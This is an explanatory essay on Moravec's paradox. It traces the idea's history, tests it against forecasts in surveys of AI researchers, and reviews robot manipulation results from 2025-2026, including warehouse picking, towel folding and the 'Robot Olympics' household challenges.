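# Moravec's paradox and whether robot manipulation is catching up with cognitive AI

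## What is Moravec's paradox, and what would it mean for robots to catch up?

Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find hard, such as chess and mathematics, have been easier for machines than tasks people find effortless, such as seeing, walking and handling objects. It is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that getting computers to match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests is "comparatively easy", while giving them a one-year-old's skills of perception and mobility is "difficult or impossible".

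Other researchers made the same observation. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert spent years on a robot meant to build with children's blocks, using a mechanical hand, a television camera and hundreds of small programs. In *Easy Things Are Hard* (1986), a section of the book *The Society of Mind*, Minsky recalled that everyday problems, such as not reusing a block that was already part of the tower, proved more complicated than the puzzles adults consider hard. He concluded that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, wrote in *Flesh and Machines* (2002) that early AI research had equated intelligence with whatever highly educated male scientists found challenging, and had left out what a four-year-old does without effort, like telling a coffee cup from a chair. In *The Language Instinct* (1994), the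 psychologist Steven Pinker summarized the lesson of thirty-five years of AI research as "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". From this he predicted that machines would threaten the jobs of stock analysts and petrochemical engineers decades before those of gardeners and cooks.

Chess is a clear example because the same game involves both thinking and handling pieces. Carnegie Mellon had built two desk-sized computers that ranked among the world's top 100 players, as long as someone typed in the moves. But Moravec's *The Universal Robot* (1991) points out that the robotics of the time could have produced only a complex and unreliable machine for finding and moving the pieces. The contrast has lasted. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), by Physical Intelligence, a company that builds AI models for robots, observes that language models can solve problems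 at the gold-medal level of the International Mathematical Olympiad but cannot write down the answer with a pencil.

Moravec attributed the pattern to evolution, which has had far longer to refine seeing and moving than reasoning. Some critics object that nobody has tested whether the pattern holds in general. Whether the gap between robot manipulation and cognitive AI has narrowed since 2015 depends on which physical skills one considers and how one measures the gap.

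### Perceiving, walking, finding the way and handling

"Perception and mobility" covers several abilities. Perception is using cameras and other sensors to work out what is where. Locomotion is moving the robot's own body, as in walking, running or dancing. Navigation is keeping track of the robot's position and choosing a route. Manipulation is changing the position or state of objects through controlled contact, with a hand, gripper or tool. Moravec listed some of these separately in 1991, when he said that a useful general-purpose robot would have to travel over rough ground and stairs, and find and manipulate most objects.

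The obstacles differ between abilities. According to *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of how AI models transfer between robot bodies, the remaining work in locomotion and navigation mostly concerns terrain, dynamics, long unsupervised operation and the robot's estimate of its own position. In manipulation, reach, grasping and contact matter more. A machine can therefore do well at one ability and badly at another. Self-driving cars and robot vacuum cleaners, for example, navigate every day but are designed to do almost no manipulation. *Robots are finally folding towels*, a December 2026 news report by DeGeurin, still ranked folding a single towel above a backflip among the trickiest things robots have learned to do.

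Perception and manipulation are harder to separate, since a robot that drops a cup may simply have misjudged where the cup was. But better object recognition alone would not have fixed three failures in *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026), which tested how well GPT-6 Astra could handle objects in simulation and on real hardware. GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose language model, trained mainly on text, images and computer tasks and not built for robots. In one task, the robot found and lifted a hat but had difficulty turning its opening towards the branch of the rack. In another, it brought a charger close to the socket, but the last small adjustments did not line the two up. It also lost its grip while unscrewing a bottle cap.

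### Why manipulation carries most of the economic weight

*Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025), a study from McKinsey's research institute, estimates that physical work fills about 35% of US working hours. It takes up more than half the working day for about 40% of workers, including construction workers, cooks and healthcare aides. The study found that most of this work requires fine motor skill, dexterity and awareness of the surroundings that machines cannot yet reproduce reliably.

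Apart from driving, which is mostly perception and navigation, it is hard to find a large occupation that a robot could fill without good hands. A robot that could see, walk and find its way but not handle things could patrol a building, inspect a pipeline, or carry a load that someone else had put on its back. Cooks and electricians are paid for work they do with their hands.

The natural boundary of cognitive AI, meaning AI whose work can be done entirely on a computer, is the work that people can do remotely. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* used a language model to label every task in a large US database of occupations, and found that about 34% could be done remotely. An earlier study by the economists Dingel and Neiman classified whole jobs instead, and found that 37% could be done remotely and that these account for 46% of wages. The remaining two-thirds of tasks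 are not all manual. If 35% of hours are physical and 34% of tasks are remote, then roughly a third of work is neither, though hours and tasks aren't directly comparable. Much of that third presumably needs a person in the room but not much handling, such as teaching a class.

Almost every job involves some handling, but a much smaller group of jobs consists mainly of it. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Gross and fine manipulation* separates gross manipulation, which is seizing, holding or turning things with the hands, from fine manipulation, which is picking, pinching or touching mainly with the fingers. The Bureau reported that more than 99.5% of workers needed each kind in 2024, but its definitions are broad enough to include a trucker's steering and a bartender's taps on a touchscreen, and handwriting counts as both. The time workers spend on each kind is more informative. The Bureau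 found that 53.0% of workers needed fine manipulation only occasionally, which means between 2% and a third of the workday, while 71.0% of furniture finishers did gross manipulation for two-thirds of the day or more.

### How a robot learns a manual task

For decades, engineers programmed robots by writing a mathematical model of the machine and its surroundings, then designing a controller for one task. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (Psiris, Argyriou and colleagues, 2026) explains that this works well in structured, predictable places such as a production line, but a new situation requires new programming. When large AI models first entered robotics, around 2018 to 2021, they recognised objects or turned spoken requests into goals, while a conventional controller still moved the arm. From about 2022, researchers increasingly trained a single model to turn camera images into movements.

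The usual method starts with teleoperation, the remote control of a robot by a person. An operator folds a towel many times by moving a pair of hand-held controllers, or a second set of arms that the robot's arms copy. A computer records, many times a second, the camera images, the robot's joint positions and the movements the operator commands. Roboticists call each complete recording a demonstration or a trajectory.

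Training turns the recordings into a policy, a model that chooses the robot's next movement. For each recorded moment, *o* is what the robot sensed, *l* is an instruction such as "fold the towel", and *a* is the movement the operator made. The policy computes its own movement, π(*o*, *l*), and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to minimize the average difference between π(*o*, *l*) and *a* across all these moments. The robot can then work without the operator. The policy takes in images and outputs a short burst of movement, the robot carries it out, and the cycle repeats with new images. This method is weak because small errors add up. If the towel slides half off the table, and no operator ever recorded a rescue from that position, the policy has no similar example to imitate.

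A policy trained from scratch only on towels will fold only towels, and probably only on the table used in training. Developers therefore begin with a robot foundation model, which is pretrained on broad robot or human-movement data and then adapted to particular tasks. The main type is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers often build a VLA on top of a model already trained on images and text from the web. That model can already recognize a sock, and developers then use robot data to train it to move one.

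Fine-tuning adapts a pretrained model to a new task by training it further on a smaller set of data. Physical Intelligence fine-tuned its VLA on a list of household chores that Benjie Holson had proposed in a blog post as a "Robot Olympics". Most of the chores needed less than nine hours of data, and turning a sock inside out took about eight. The company also fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model with no robot pretraining, and that model completed none of the chores. So a few hours of data were enough only because the VLA had already been trained on much more robot data.

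The same comparison shows why robotics papers often give two scores. The success rate is the share of attempts the robot completes in full, and task progress is the average share of a task's steps it completes. The model without robot pretraining had a success rate of zero and task progress of 9%. A customer who wants clean pans will care about the success rate, but task progress shows early improvement that the success rate misses.

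Developers mainly want a foundation model to transfer, which means succeeding on objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. The most demanding form is zero-shot performance, where the robot attempts a task without any demonstration of it or training on it. The sock-turning robot's performance was not zero-shot, because it had eight hours of practice material. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), a survey comparing robot learning with the brain, contrasts robots with a child, who keeps learning with one body for years. A robot policy normally stops learning once it is deployed, and careless fine-tuning afterwards can erase skills it already had. The survey adds that policies trained on more than a million trajectories still fail at things a seven-year-old can do. That comparison is sweeping, since its examples of what a seven-year-old can do include playing the piano, but the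 point about learning after deployment doesn't depend on it.

### Three ways to measure catching up

Videos of robots are a poor basis for measurement. Newman (2026) warns in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that a clip may show the only success in a hundred attempts. Even with accurate counts of successes and attempts for both kinds of work, there would be three reasonable ways to compare them.

One measure is the level gap, the difference between the shares of cognitive and manual tasks that machines do as well as people. Yee and colleagues judged that, with the technology of late 2025, software could in principle do tasks that fill 44% of US working hours and robots could do tasks that fill 13%. About 65% of hours are nonphysical and 35% physical, so software could do roughly 68% of the nonphysical work and robots roughly 37% of the physical work. The level gap is therefore roughly 30 percentage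 points. The gap for manipulation alone would probably be larger, because the physical total includes driving. Both shares also count abilities that developers have demonstrated only in a laboratory.

The time lag is the number of years between a cognitive milestone and a comparable manual one. The relative rate of improvement is the factor by which manual ability has grown over some period, divided by the factor for cognitive ability over the same period. A value above 1 means manual ability has grown proportionally faster.

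These measures can disagree about the same history. The numbers below are invented.

| | Year 0 | Year 10 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive tasks that machines do as well as people | 40% | 95% | 2.4 times as many |
| Manual tasks that machines do as well as people | 10% | 50% | 5 times as many |
| Level gap | 30 points | 45 points | wider |
| When cognitive AI had reached that year's manual share | 12 years before Year 0 | Year 3 | |
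| Time lag | 12 years | 7 years | shorter |

Whether robots are catching up with cognitive AI depends on the measure. The level gap has widened, but the time lag has shrunk by five years, and the relative rate is about 2.1 in the robots' favour.

The relative rate is the easiest of the three to skew, because it depends on whether one counts successes or failures. In the invented decade, the share of manual tasks still beyond machines fell by less than half, from 90% to 50%, while the share of cognitive tasks still beyond them fell twelvefold, from 60% to 5%. Counting failures therefore makes cognitive AI seem to have improved much faster, even though the data are the same. A low starting point also makes relative gains look large. Going from 1% to 5% is a fivefold gain, but hardly any employer would notice it.

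The level gap can narrow simply because the share of cognitive tasks that machines can do has a maximum. Once machines do 95% of the cognitive tasks on a list, that share can rise by only five more points, so steady manual progress will narrow the gap even if cognitive AI is still improving quickly on problems too hard for the list. The gap also depends on how well a machine must do a task for it to count. A robot that raises its success rate at folding towels from 10% to 50% has improved a great deal, but a count of tasks done at human level would not change, because the robot still does not fold towels as well as a person.

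For anyone planning around automation, the time lag is the most useful of the three but also the hardest to determine. Measuring it requires comparable milestones, and few pairs match as closely as playing chess and moving the pieces. There is no agreed manual counterpart to a gold medal in mathematics, for example. Until robots reach the manual milestone, only the minimum lag is known. In the table, cognitive AI reaches 95% in Year 10, when manual ability is at 50%. The table doesn't show when manual ability will reach 95%, so the lag at that level could be three years or thirty.

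## Has the paradox ever been tested?

The paradox has apparently never been tested. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), Princeton University computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reports finding plenty of talks and videos that repeat the paradox as fact, but no empirical test of it. He says a test would involve rating how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, then checking whether the tasks that are harder for people tend to be easier for AI. The difficulty is choosing the sample. Narayanan argues that AI researchers mostly notice the tasks that fit the paradox, so it would look true to them whether or not it was.

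### How a choice of tasks can create the pattern

Researchers seldom write about tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is or playing tic-tac-toe, because programmers solve thousands of them. They also seldom discuss tasks that are hard for both, such as picking hit songs, predicting stock prices or reading an undeciphered script, because they make almost no progress on them.

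That leaves the tasks on which people and machines differ. Researchers are drawn to tasks like soccer, which is easy for people and hard for machines, because people show that it can be done. Web search is hard for people and easy for machines, and companies invest in it because it makes their users more productive. Examples drawn from AI research will therefore mostly be of these two kinds.

Some invented numbers show how strong the effect could be. Suppose there are 400 tasks, 100 in each of the four groups. Let *a* be the number that are easy for both people and machines, *d* the number that are hard for both, and *b* and *c* the numbers in the two mixed groups. The correlation between the two kinds of difficulty is then

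φ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √[(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)]

which runs from −1 to 1. With 100 tasks in every group it is zero: knowing that a task is easy for people says nothing about whether it is easy for machines. Now suppose researchers pay attention to all 200 mixed tasks but to only 10 from each of the other two groups. The correlation becomes (10 × 10 − 100 × 100) / (110 × 110), or about −0.82. Among the tasks they still notice, machines can easily do only 10 of the 110 that people find easy. No task has become any harder or easier.

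The same filter would produce a negative correlation even if the reverse of Moravec's paradox were true. In each row below, researchers notice every mixed task and one in ten of the rest.

| Tasks in each matching group (easy for both, hard for both) | Tasks in each mixed group | True correlation | Correlation researchers see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50 | +0.50 | −0.54 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | −0.82 |
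| 50 | 150 | −0.50 | −0.94 |

A researcher who sees a strong negative correlation can't tell which row describes the world. The subtitle of Narayanan's essay calls the paradox "neither true nor useful", but selection alone can't show that it is untrue, because the last row is as compatible with the argument as the first. The size of the distortion is also unknown, because nobody has measured how many of the matching tasks researchers ignore. If they ignored only half, a true correlation of zero would look like −0.33, which is a much weaker illusion.

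The objection is strongest against the slogan that hard things are easy and easy things are hard, because the slogan covers every task. Moravec made a narrower comparison, between checkers or intelligence tests and the skills of a one-year-old. That comparison can be tested without sampling every conceivable task, using a list of reasoning tasks and a list of physical tasks that were both written before the results were known.

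### What Newell called a myth

Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, called the idea behind the paradox a "myth" in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (1983), five years before Moravec's book appeared. The remark comes from a passage about how the field split up, though Newell's standing makes it easy to cite as an early refutation.

In the late 1950s, some researchers were building machines that learned to recognize letters, speech and images. Others were writing programs that played games, solved puzzles and proved theorems. The people writing theorem-provers thought recognition was shallow. Newell wrote that this contrast led to the belief that higher reasoning was fairly easy to automate, while abilities that people share with animals, such as recognition, were very hard. Those who held this belief saw recognition as the foundation of intelligence and problem-solving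 as an add-on.

Newell was rejecting that belief, but in the passage he gave no evidence about how hard either kind of task was, and he did not mention hands or walking. He had also spent his career on the problem-solving side and warned readers that the essay was by a partisan. His remark does support Narayanan on one point, that what looked easy to a researcher in 1960 depended partly on which tools the researcher used.

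### Two task lists written in advance

Two surveys of AI researchers come close to providing the lists that a test needs. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed 352 researchers in May and June 2016, all of whom had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. The researchers forecast when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks, with a few dozen people answering for each. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) repeated the survey in October 2023 with 2,778 researchers. The new survey kept the 32 tasks, added seven, and collected about 250 estimates per task.

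Respondents estimated when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The median forecast is the year when the average curve reaches 50%.

The table below covers the manual tasks on the lists and a selection of the cognitive ones, with forecasts given as calendar years. "By 2033" means the median forecast fell within ten years of the 2023 survey.

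| Task, as the surveys worded it | 2016 median | 2023 median | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical** | | | |
| "Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee" | 2022 | By 2033 | Not met; nearly five years late by the 2016 forecast |
| "Physically assemble any LEGO set given the pieces and instructions", with "non-specialized robotics hardware" | 2024 | By 2033 | Not met; about two years late by the 2016 forecast |
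| "Beat the fastest human runners in a 5 kilometer race through city streets", with "a bipedal robot body" | 2028 | By 2033 | Met in effect in April 2026; about two years early |
| "physically install the electrical wiring in a new home, without more input from humans" | Not asked | 2040 | Not met, and not yet due |
| **Cognitive** | | | |
| "Write concise, efficient, human-readable Python code to implement simple algorithms like quicksort" | 2024 | By 2033 | Met by early 2023; at least a year early |
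| "build a website from scratch that can handle payment processing", from a specification and with no further help | Not asked | By 2028 | Met; early |
| "download and finetune an existing open source LLM, without more input from humans" | Not asked | By 2028 | Met; early |
| "Perform as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition" | 2050 | By 2033 | Met in November 2025; 24 years early by the 2016 forecast |
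| "Routinely and autonomously prove mathematical theorems that are publishable in top mathematics journals today", which includes "generating the theorems to prove" | 2059 | 2045 | Proofs met in 2026, 19 years early by the later forecast; choosing what to prove is less clear |
| Given several "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics" of the Millennium Prize kind, "solve one without more input from humans" | Not asked | 2050 | Met in September 2026; 24 years early |

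The Putnam is a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 papers, on which the best student scored 90. The Millennium problem is Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI's agents solved it, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). A mathematician disputes the credit, so it is debatable whether they did so "without more input from humans", though AI solved other famous problems within three months. The theorem task is the hardest to score because people had posed most of the problems that AI settled in 2026.

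Nobody has staged the 5-kilometer race. But in April 2026 a humanoid robot built by the company Honor ran a half marathon in Beijing in about 50 minutes, faster than the human world record. At that pace it would cover 5 kilometers in about 12 minutes, faster than any human has run that distance.

The forecast dates are less firm than they look. In both surveys, half of the respondents estimated how many years a task would take to reach a given probability, and the other half estimated its probability by a given year. Respondents who were given a year generally forecast later dates. For machines that outperform people at every task, the 2023 medians were 34 years and 17 years, depending only on how the question was asked. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which lists different medians from the 2016 survey, gives 2026 for Lego and 2066 for the theorems. The Lego task is therefore either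 two years late or only just due, depending on the median used, while the Putnam result is very early by any of the medians.

### What the forecasters expected, and what happened

The surveyed researchers' forecasts suggest that they did not believe in Moravec's paradox. Grace (2017) noted that respondents put only four of the 32 tasks more than ten years away under both ways of asking the question: translating a newly found language from a single parallel text, writing a bestseller, winning the Putnam and proving publishable theorems. All four are cognitive. Laundry had a median of 5.6 years. The pattern was much the same in the 2023 survey, where six of the 39 tasks had medians more than ten years away and the only physical one was wiring a house. Respondents expected a robot to wire a house about five years before a machine could routinely prove publishable theorems, and about ten years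 before one could solve a Millennium-type problem.

The Putnam forecast did come forward between the surveys, from 34 years to less than ten, which was unusual. In the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared 18 of the 2016 forecasts with later ones and found that 15 had moved later. Yet in their chart of the 2023 forecasts, ordered roughly from soonest to latest, laundry and Lego still come before the Putnam. A machine matched the best Putnam entrants two years after those forecasts, but no machine has yet done either manual task.

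One way to score the paradox against the experts is to compare tasks in pairs. The two handling tasks from 2016 (laundry and Lego) and the three cognitive tasks in the table from the same year (simple Python code, the Putnam and publishable theorems) form six pairs of one manual and one cognitive task. The rule that the cognitive task comes first was right for all six. The experts' median forecasts had the right order for one pair, Lego and Python, and those forecasts were only 0.2 years apart. If the theorems are left out because machines may not yet be choosing which theorems to prove, four pairs remain, and the rule is right for all four while the experts are right for one.

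So Narayanan's claim that the paradox has no predictive power is too strong, at least for handling objects. On this small list, the paradox, which dates from the 1980s, predicted the order of the tasks better than hundreds of machine-learning researchers did.

Moravec had classed mobility as difficult, yet robots outran people in the race about two years sooner than the forecasters had expected. Adding the race brings the comparison to nine pairs. Machines matched the best Putnam entrants a few months before the robot's run. But the run probably came before machines were routinely proving publishable theorems, so the rule gets one pair wrong.

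The slogan also fails within the cognitive tasks. Machines wrote simple Python code first, then matched the best Putnam entrants, then solved a Millennium problem, which is roughly the order in which people would rank them from easiest to hardest. If tasks that are hard for people were generally easy for machines, the order should have been reversed. The surveys therefore support a comparison between reasoning and handling, but they count against that general rule.

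The paradox also doesn't predict when a skill will be automated. Based on it, a clothing store in 2016 could have expected robots to fold clothes only after machines could do the work of mathematicians, but could not have known whether that meant 2027 or 2060. Narayanan points out that computer vision was a standard example of something hard for AI until deep learning brought a sudden advance around 2012. Anyone relying on the paradox would have had no warning. Narayanan calls this reliance "false comfort" and thinks robotics could surprise people in the same way.

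### How much weight the test can bear

The test relies on very few manual tasks. Only three of the 32 tasks in 2016 needed a robot body, and two of those involved handling objects. The 2023 survey added one more, the wiring, which is not expected for over a decade. The same two manual tasks appear in all six pairs, so the pairs provide less evidence than six separate comparisons would. A year of strong progress in robot folding would change the score considerably.

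The wording is also stricter for some tasks than for others. The laundry task sets a standard for speed as well as quality. Slow folding robots have existed for years, and a task that read "fold a pile of laundry" might already count as done. None of the mathematical tasks in the table has an explicit speed requirement. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution took about 10,000 agents 88 hours, or roughly a hundred years of total machine time, and it still counts in full, while a robot that spent an hour on a shirt would fail. Speed is a fair requirement in a shop, where a slow folder is of little use, but part of the difference in the table comes from the standard rather than the ability. On the other hand, the laundry robot only has to match the median employee, whereas the Putnam and the race require matching the best humans.

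A task can also go undone because nobody has tried hard enough. The respondents in 2016 rated beating the best human players at Angry Birds, a video game, as the easiest of the 32 tasks, with a median estimate of three years. In early 2023, more than six years later, no program was publicly known to have done it. Angry Birds is unlikely to be harder than the Putnam. More probably, few well-funded labs cared about it, which is what Narayanan would expect if progress follows researchers' interests. The same might be true of the Lego task, which requires a robot to build any set on sale, since it is hard to see who would pay for that. Lack of effort is a poor explanation for laundry, though, because Physical Intelligence and other companies have worked on folding for years, and a robot that folded as well and as fast as a shop employee would have obvious buyers.

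Writing a list in advance stops people from picking examples to suit the outcome, but it doesn't remove the selection that Narayanan describes. AI researchers wrote these lists, and they had little reason to include tasks that computers already did well or that seemed hopeless. The surveys can therefore show how handling and reasoning compared only among unsolved tasks that interested researchers in 2016, not across a random sample of everything people do at work. A better test would draw tasks from a database of occupations, set a standard of quality and speed for each, and record every year which standards machines had met.

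The survey's respondents had published on machine learning, but many had probably never programmed a robot arm. Roboticists might have been less hopeful about laundry. Grace and colleagues suggested surveying experts in robotics, and compared their results with a survey that had done so. The median date for AI as capable as people in that survey was 2065 among roboticists and 2061 among AI experts. But the question covered AI in general, so the answers don't show what roboticists thought about folding laundry.

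### Is open-ended reasoning still unsolved?

Narayanan also doubted the paradox's claim that reasoning is easy for machines. He argues in the essay that programs reason well in closed domains with complete rules, such as chess, and badly in open ones. In January 2026 he wrote that AI able to replace human expertise in open-ended fields like law or scientific research was "still very much unsolved". If he is right, machines lag in much paid cognitive work as well as in manual work, and the paradox's contrast between the two is weaker than it looks.

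Eleven months later, the claim needs to be narrower. Unlike a chess player, a solver working on a famous open problem has no list of legal moves short enough to search, and must invent an approach. AI systems did this repeatedly in 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), an analysis by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months.

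However, Narayanan also suggests in the essay that the real limit on AI reasoning may be a lack of "verifiers", meaning ways to get fast and accurate feedback on whether an answer is good. A program can check a formal proof, but nothing comparable can check a legal argument, so a system cannot practice on millions of legal arguments and learn which ones work. If this explanation is right, AI should succeed in mathematics and programming sooner than in law and much of science. The results of 2026 fit it quite well, even though they make the essay's broader statement that open-ended reasoning is unsolved out of date.

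Studies of research work also suggest that AI is much better at some cognitive tasks than others. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models a different kind of task, assignments drawn from its own work, and graded the results by hand. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any assignment. They tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for a first attempt and miss the most important findings. Any comparison between robots and cognitive AI therefore depends on which cognitive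 work it includes, because robot manipulation is much further behind AI's ability to prove theorems than behind its ability to decide which findings in a report matter.

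## What can robots do with their hands in 2025 and 2026?

By late 2026, robots were picking goods in warehouses and folding towels for paying customers. In demonstrations they could also wash a greasy pan, turn a key and spread peanut butter, but they were slow, failed often and mostly used objects they had trained on. In the broadest recent assessment, published in February 2026, Epoch AI judged that assembling flat-pack furniture and cooking a meal from scratch were still far off.

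### How Epoch AI rated eleven manual tasks

In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) rated eleven manipulation tasks and three navigation tasks for Epoch AI. They considered only robots that perceive and act without human control, which excludes most industrial robots because those repeat a script or follow an operator. They placed each task in one of five categories based on the robot that did it best, whatever its shape.

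| Category | Meaning | Manipulation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Production deployment | In commercial use, with proven economic value and adequate safety and quality | Picking and placing items of varying fragility and weight |
| Pilot deployment | In real use, but in few places or for a narrow purpose | None |
| Validated in lab | Most of the required abilities work fairly reliably in controlled settings | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
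| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

All three navigation tasks were in pilot or production deployment.

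The ratings depend heavily on how Rivière and Denain defined each task. CATL, a Chinese battery maker, says its humanoid robots plug connectors into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. The connectors hang on flexible cables, which are hard for robots to handle because they twist and sag. CATL's result is one of the strongest manual results in the assessment, but cable insertion still ranks in the second-lowest category because the task was to wire a cramped PC case, which no robot had tried.

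### Picking and folding for paying customers

Amazon's Vulcan is the clearest example of a robot handling varied objects at work. It is a fixed arm that takes items from storage pods and stows items in compartments, adjusting its grip for anything from a book to a bag of Skittles. Rivière and Denain judged its speed on each operation to be close to a person's. Roboticists they interviewed put the reliability of warehouse deployments like this one above 99%, and possibly at 99.9%. A person would have to deal with ten items in every thousand at 99% reliability, and one in every thousand at 99.9%.

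Amazon has made Vulcan's job easier by keeping people out of the work area and bringing the shelves to the arm, which can move only a short way in any direction. Boston Dynamics' Stretch also has a narrow job. It unloads heavy cardboard boxes from containers for the clothing company Gap, apparently faster than people do, but an employee has to bring the robot to the right spot first.

The best evidence for folding comes from DYNA Robotics. Its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, with a success rate of 99.4%, or about five failures. DYNA put the speed at roughly 60% of a person's, which is hard to reconcile with the count. The robot averaged about one napkin every 100 seconds, so a person would need about a minute for each. Few people take that long to fold a napkin, though this fold may have been elaborate.

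In a commercial deployment, DYNA's robot folded over 200,000 towels for ten business clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. That is about 220 towels a day for each client, which a person could probably fold in under two hours. The deployment is small and covers uniform items. DYNA has also demonstrated its robot folding shirts of different fabrics and sizes at about 40 an hour, and working in an office lobby and a parking lot. Because these were demonstrations, Rivière and Denain left laundry in the "validated in lab" category.

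Other commercial robots are slower or need more supervision. In May 2026 a writer for the newsletter Understanding AI (2026) watched a robot from the Chinese company Galbot take boxes of medicine off a shelf and drop them into a chute, at about 40 seconds a box. Galbot said newer installations were twice as fast. The company has to train the robot on each product the warehouse adds, which it said takes five minutes. A customer that packs orders reports on Physical Intelligence's website that success rates and speed have risen with each new model, but it still employs a remote team that steps in when the robots get stuck.

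### What works in the laboratory

The table below gives the main laboratory results that Rivière and Denain cite. The developers reported the success rates themselves. Some of the speeds are rough estimates because companies often speed up their videos.

| Developer and task | Success rate | Speed | Worked with new objects or in new places? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure, sorting packages for an hour | 95% | About four times slower than a worker | Not shown |
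| Physical Intelligence, folding T-shirts and shorts | 95% | About five times slower than a person on simple items | Yes: 50 unfamiliar items in a new home |
| Physical Intelligence, folding harder items such as jeans | 75% | At least ten times slower for jeans | Not reported separately |
| Google DeepMind, lacing shoes | 70% on the easy version, 40% on the messy one | About four times slower | Not shown |
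| ByteDance, threading laces through eyelets | 83% | About five times slower | Not shown |
| A research team, inserting four types of rigid connector | 100% | 27 seconds each | Not reported |

Figure's hour-long video of its humanoid robot sorting packages stands out because it is uncut. The robot turned packages so a scanner could read the barcodes, moved cardboard boxes quickly, and flattened soft plastic mailers. It sometimes struggled but recovered each time without a long delay.

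Rivière and Denain argue that low speed is not the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. This is only partly convincing for paid work, since the robot must still be at least 40% as fast as a person to match an eight-hour shift. At a quarter of a worker's speed, Figure's robot would do about five hours' worth of work in a day. Speed matters less at home, where hardly anyone minds if the laundry takes all afternoon.

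They consider transfer to new settings the main bottleneck, and Physical Intelligence has the best evidence that robots can do it. One of its earlier models, trained on data from about 104 homes, tidied bedrooms and made beds in homes it had never seen. It did nearly as well as a model trained on data from the test homes, though it often failed on the first try.

Robots could do parts of the other household tasks. Figure's robot loaded plates and glasses into a dishwasher, added detergent and started it, about 40% slower than a person, but it didn't handle forks or knives. A humanoid running software from the Chinese company MindOn watered plants but spilled water on the leaves and the floor. Tesla's Optimus dropped a trash bag into an outdoor bin. A robot from Loki Robotics took a bag out of a building by elevator but couldn't tie the bag shut because it had only one arm.

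### Furniture and cooking

The closest thing to furniture assembly that Rivière and Denain found was a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, that held planks in position for a simple IKEA shelf while a person drove all the screws. The robot handled only one type of plank, and the last plank had special handles attached, presumably because the robot could not grip it otherwise.

Robots have demonstrated only parts of the job of cooking. A robot called Zippy cooks meat on a griddle for professional chefs, including one with two Michelin stars, at about 60% of human speed, but people peel and cut the ingredients beforehand. Other robots have made an omelet, cooked shrimp and put together a peanut butter sandwich. Only specialized kitchen machines have made pasta or a salad.

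Cooking is rated low partly because its definition is demanding. The robot had to make a sandwich, a pasta dish and a salad, and then learn similar recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations each. Rivière and Denain acknowledge that this is a higher bar than the one for furniture. But cooking would be hard under any definition, because a robot often can't undo a mistake such as overcooking shrimp, whereas it can pick up a towel it has dropped.

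### The Robot Olympics

In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, a set of 15 household challenges, after a humanoid robot competition in Beijing had disappointed him. He thought people wanted robots to do chores rather than kickbox. To win a medal, a team had to submit an uncut, normal-speed video of a general-purpose robot doing the task on its own, taking at most ten times as long as Holson did.

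Holson chose tasks that he thought existing methods could not do. Most robots could not sense touch or wrist force, could do little with their fingers except open and close them, and were accurate to one to three centimeters. Such robots are suited to handling towels, but Holson expected tasks involving keys and peanut butter to require new techniques.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
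| Doors | Push open a round-knob door: *IHMC Robotics* | Push through a self-closing door: *unclaimed* | Pull open a self-closing door and go through: *Physical Intelligence* |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: *Physical Intelligence* | Turn a sock inside out: *Physical Intelligence* | Hang up and button a dress shirt: *unclaimed* |
| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels: *Physical Intelligence* | Make a peanut butter sandwich: *Physical Intelligence* | Use a key: *Physical Intelligence, in an easier form* |
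| Fingertips | Roll up matched socks: *Sunday Robotics* | Use a dog poop bag: *Physical Intelligence* | Peel an orange without tools: *unclaimed* |
| Wet tasks | Wipe a counter with a sponge: *Physical Intelligence* | Wash peanut butter off its own gripper: *Physical Intelligence* | Wash a greasy pan: *Physical Intelligence* |

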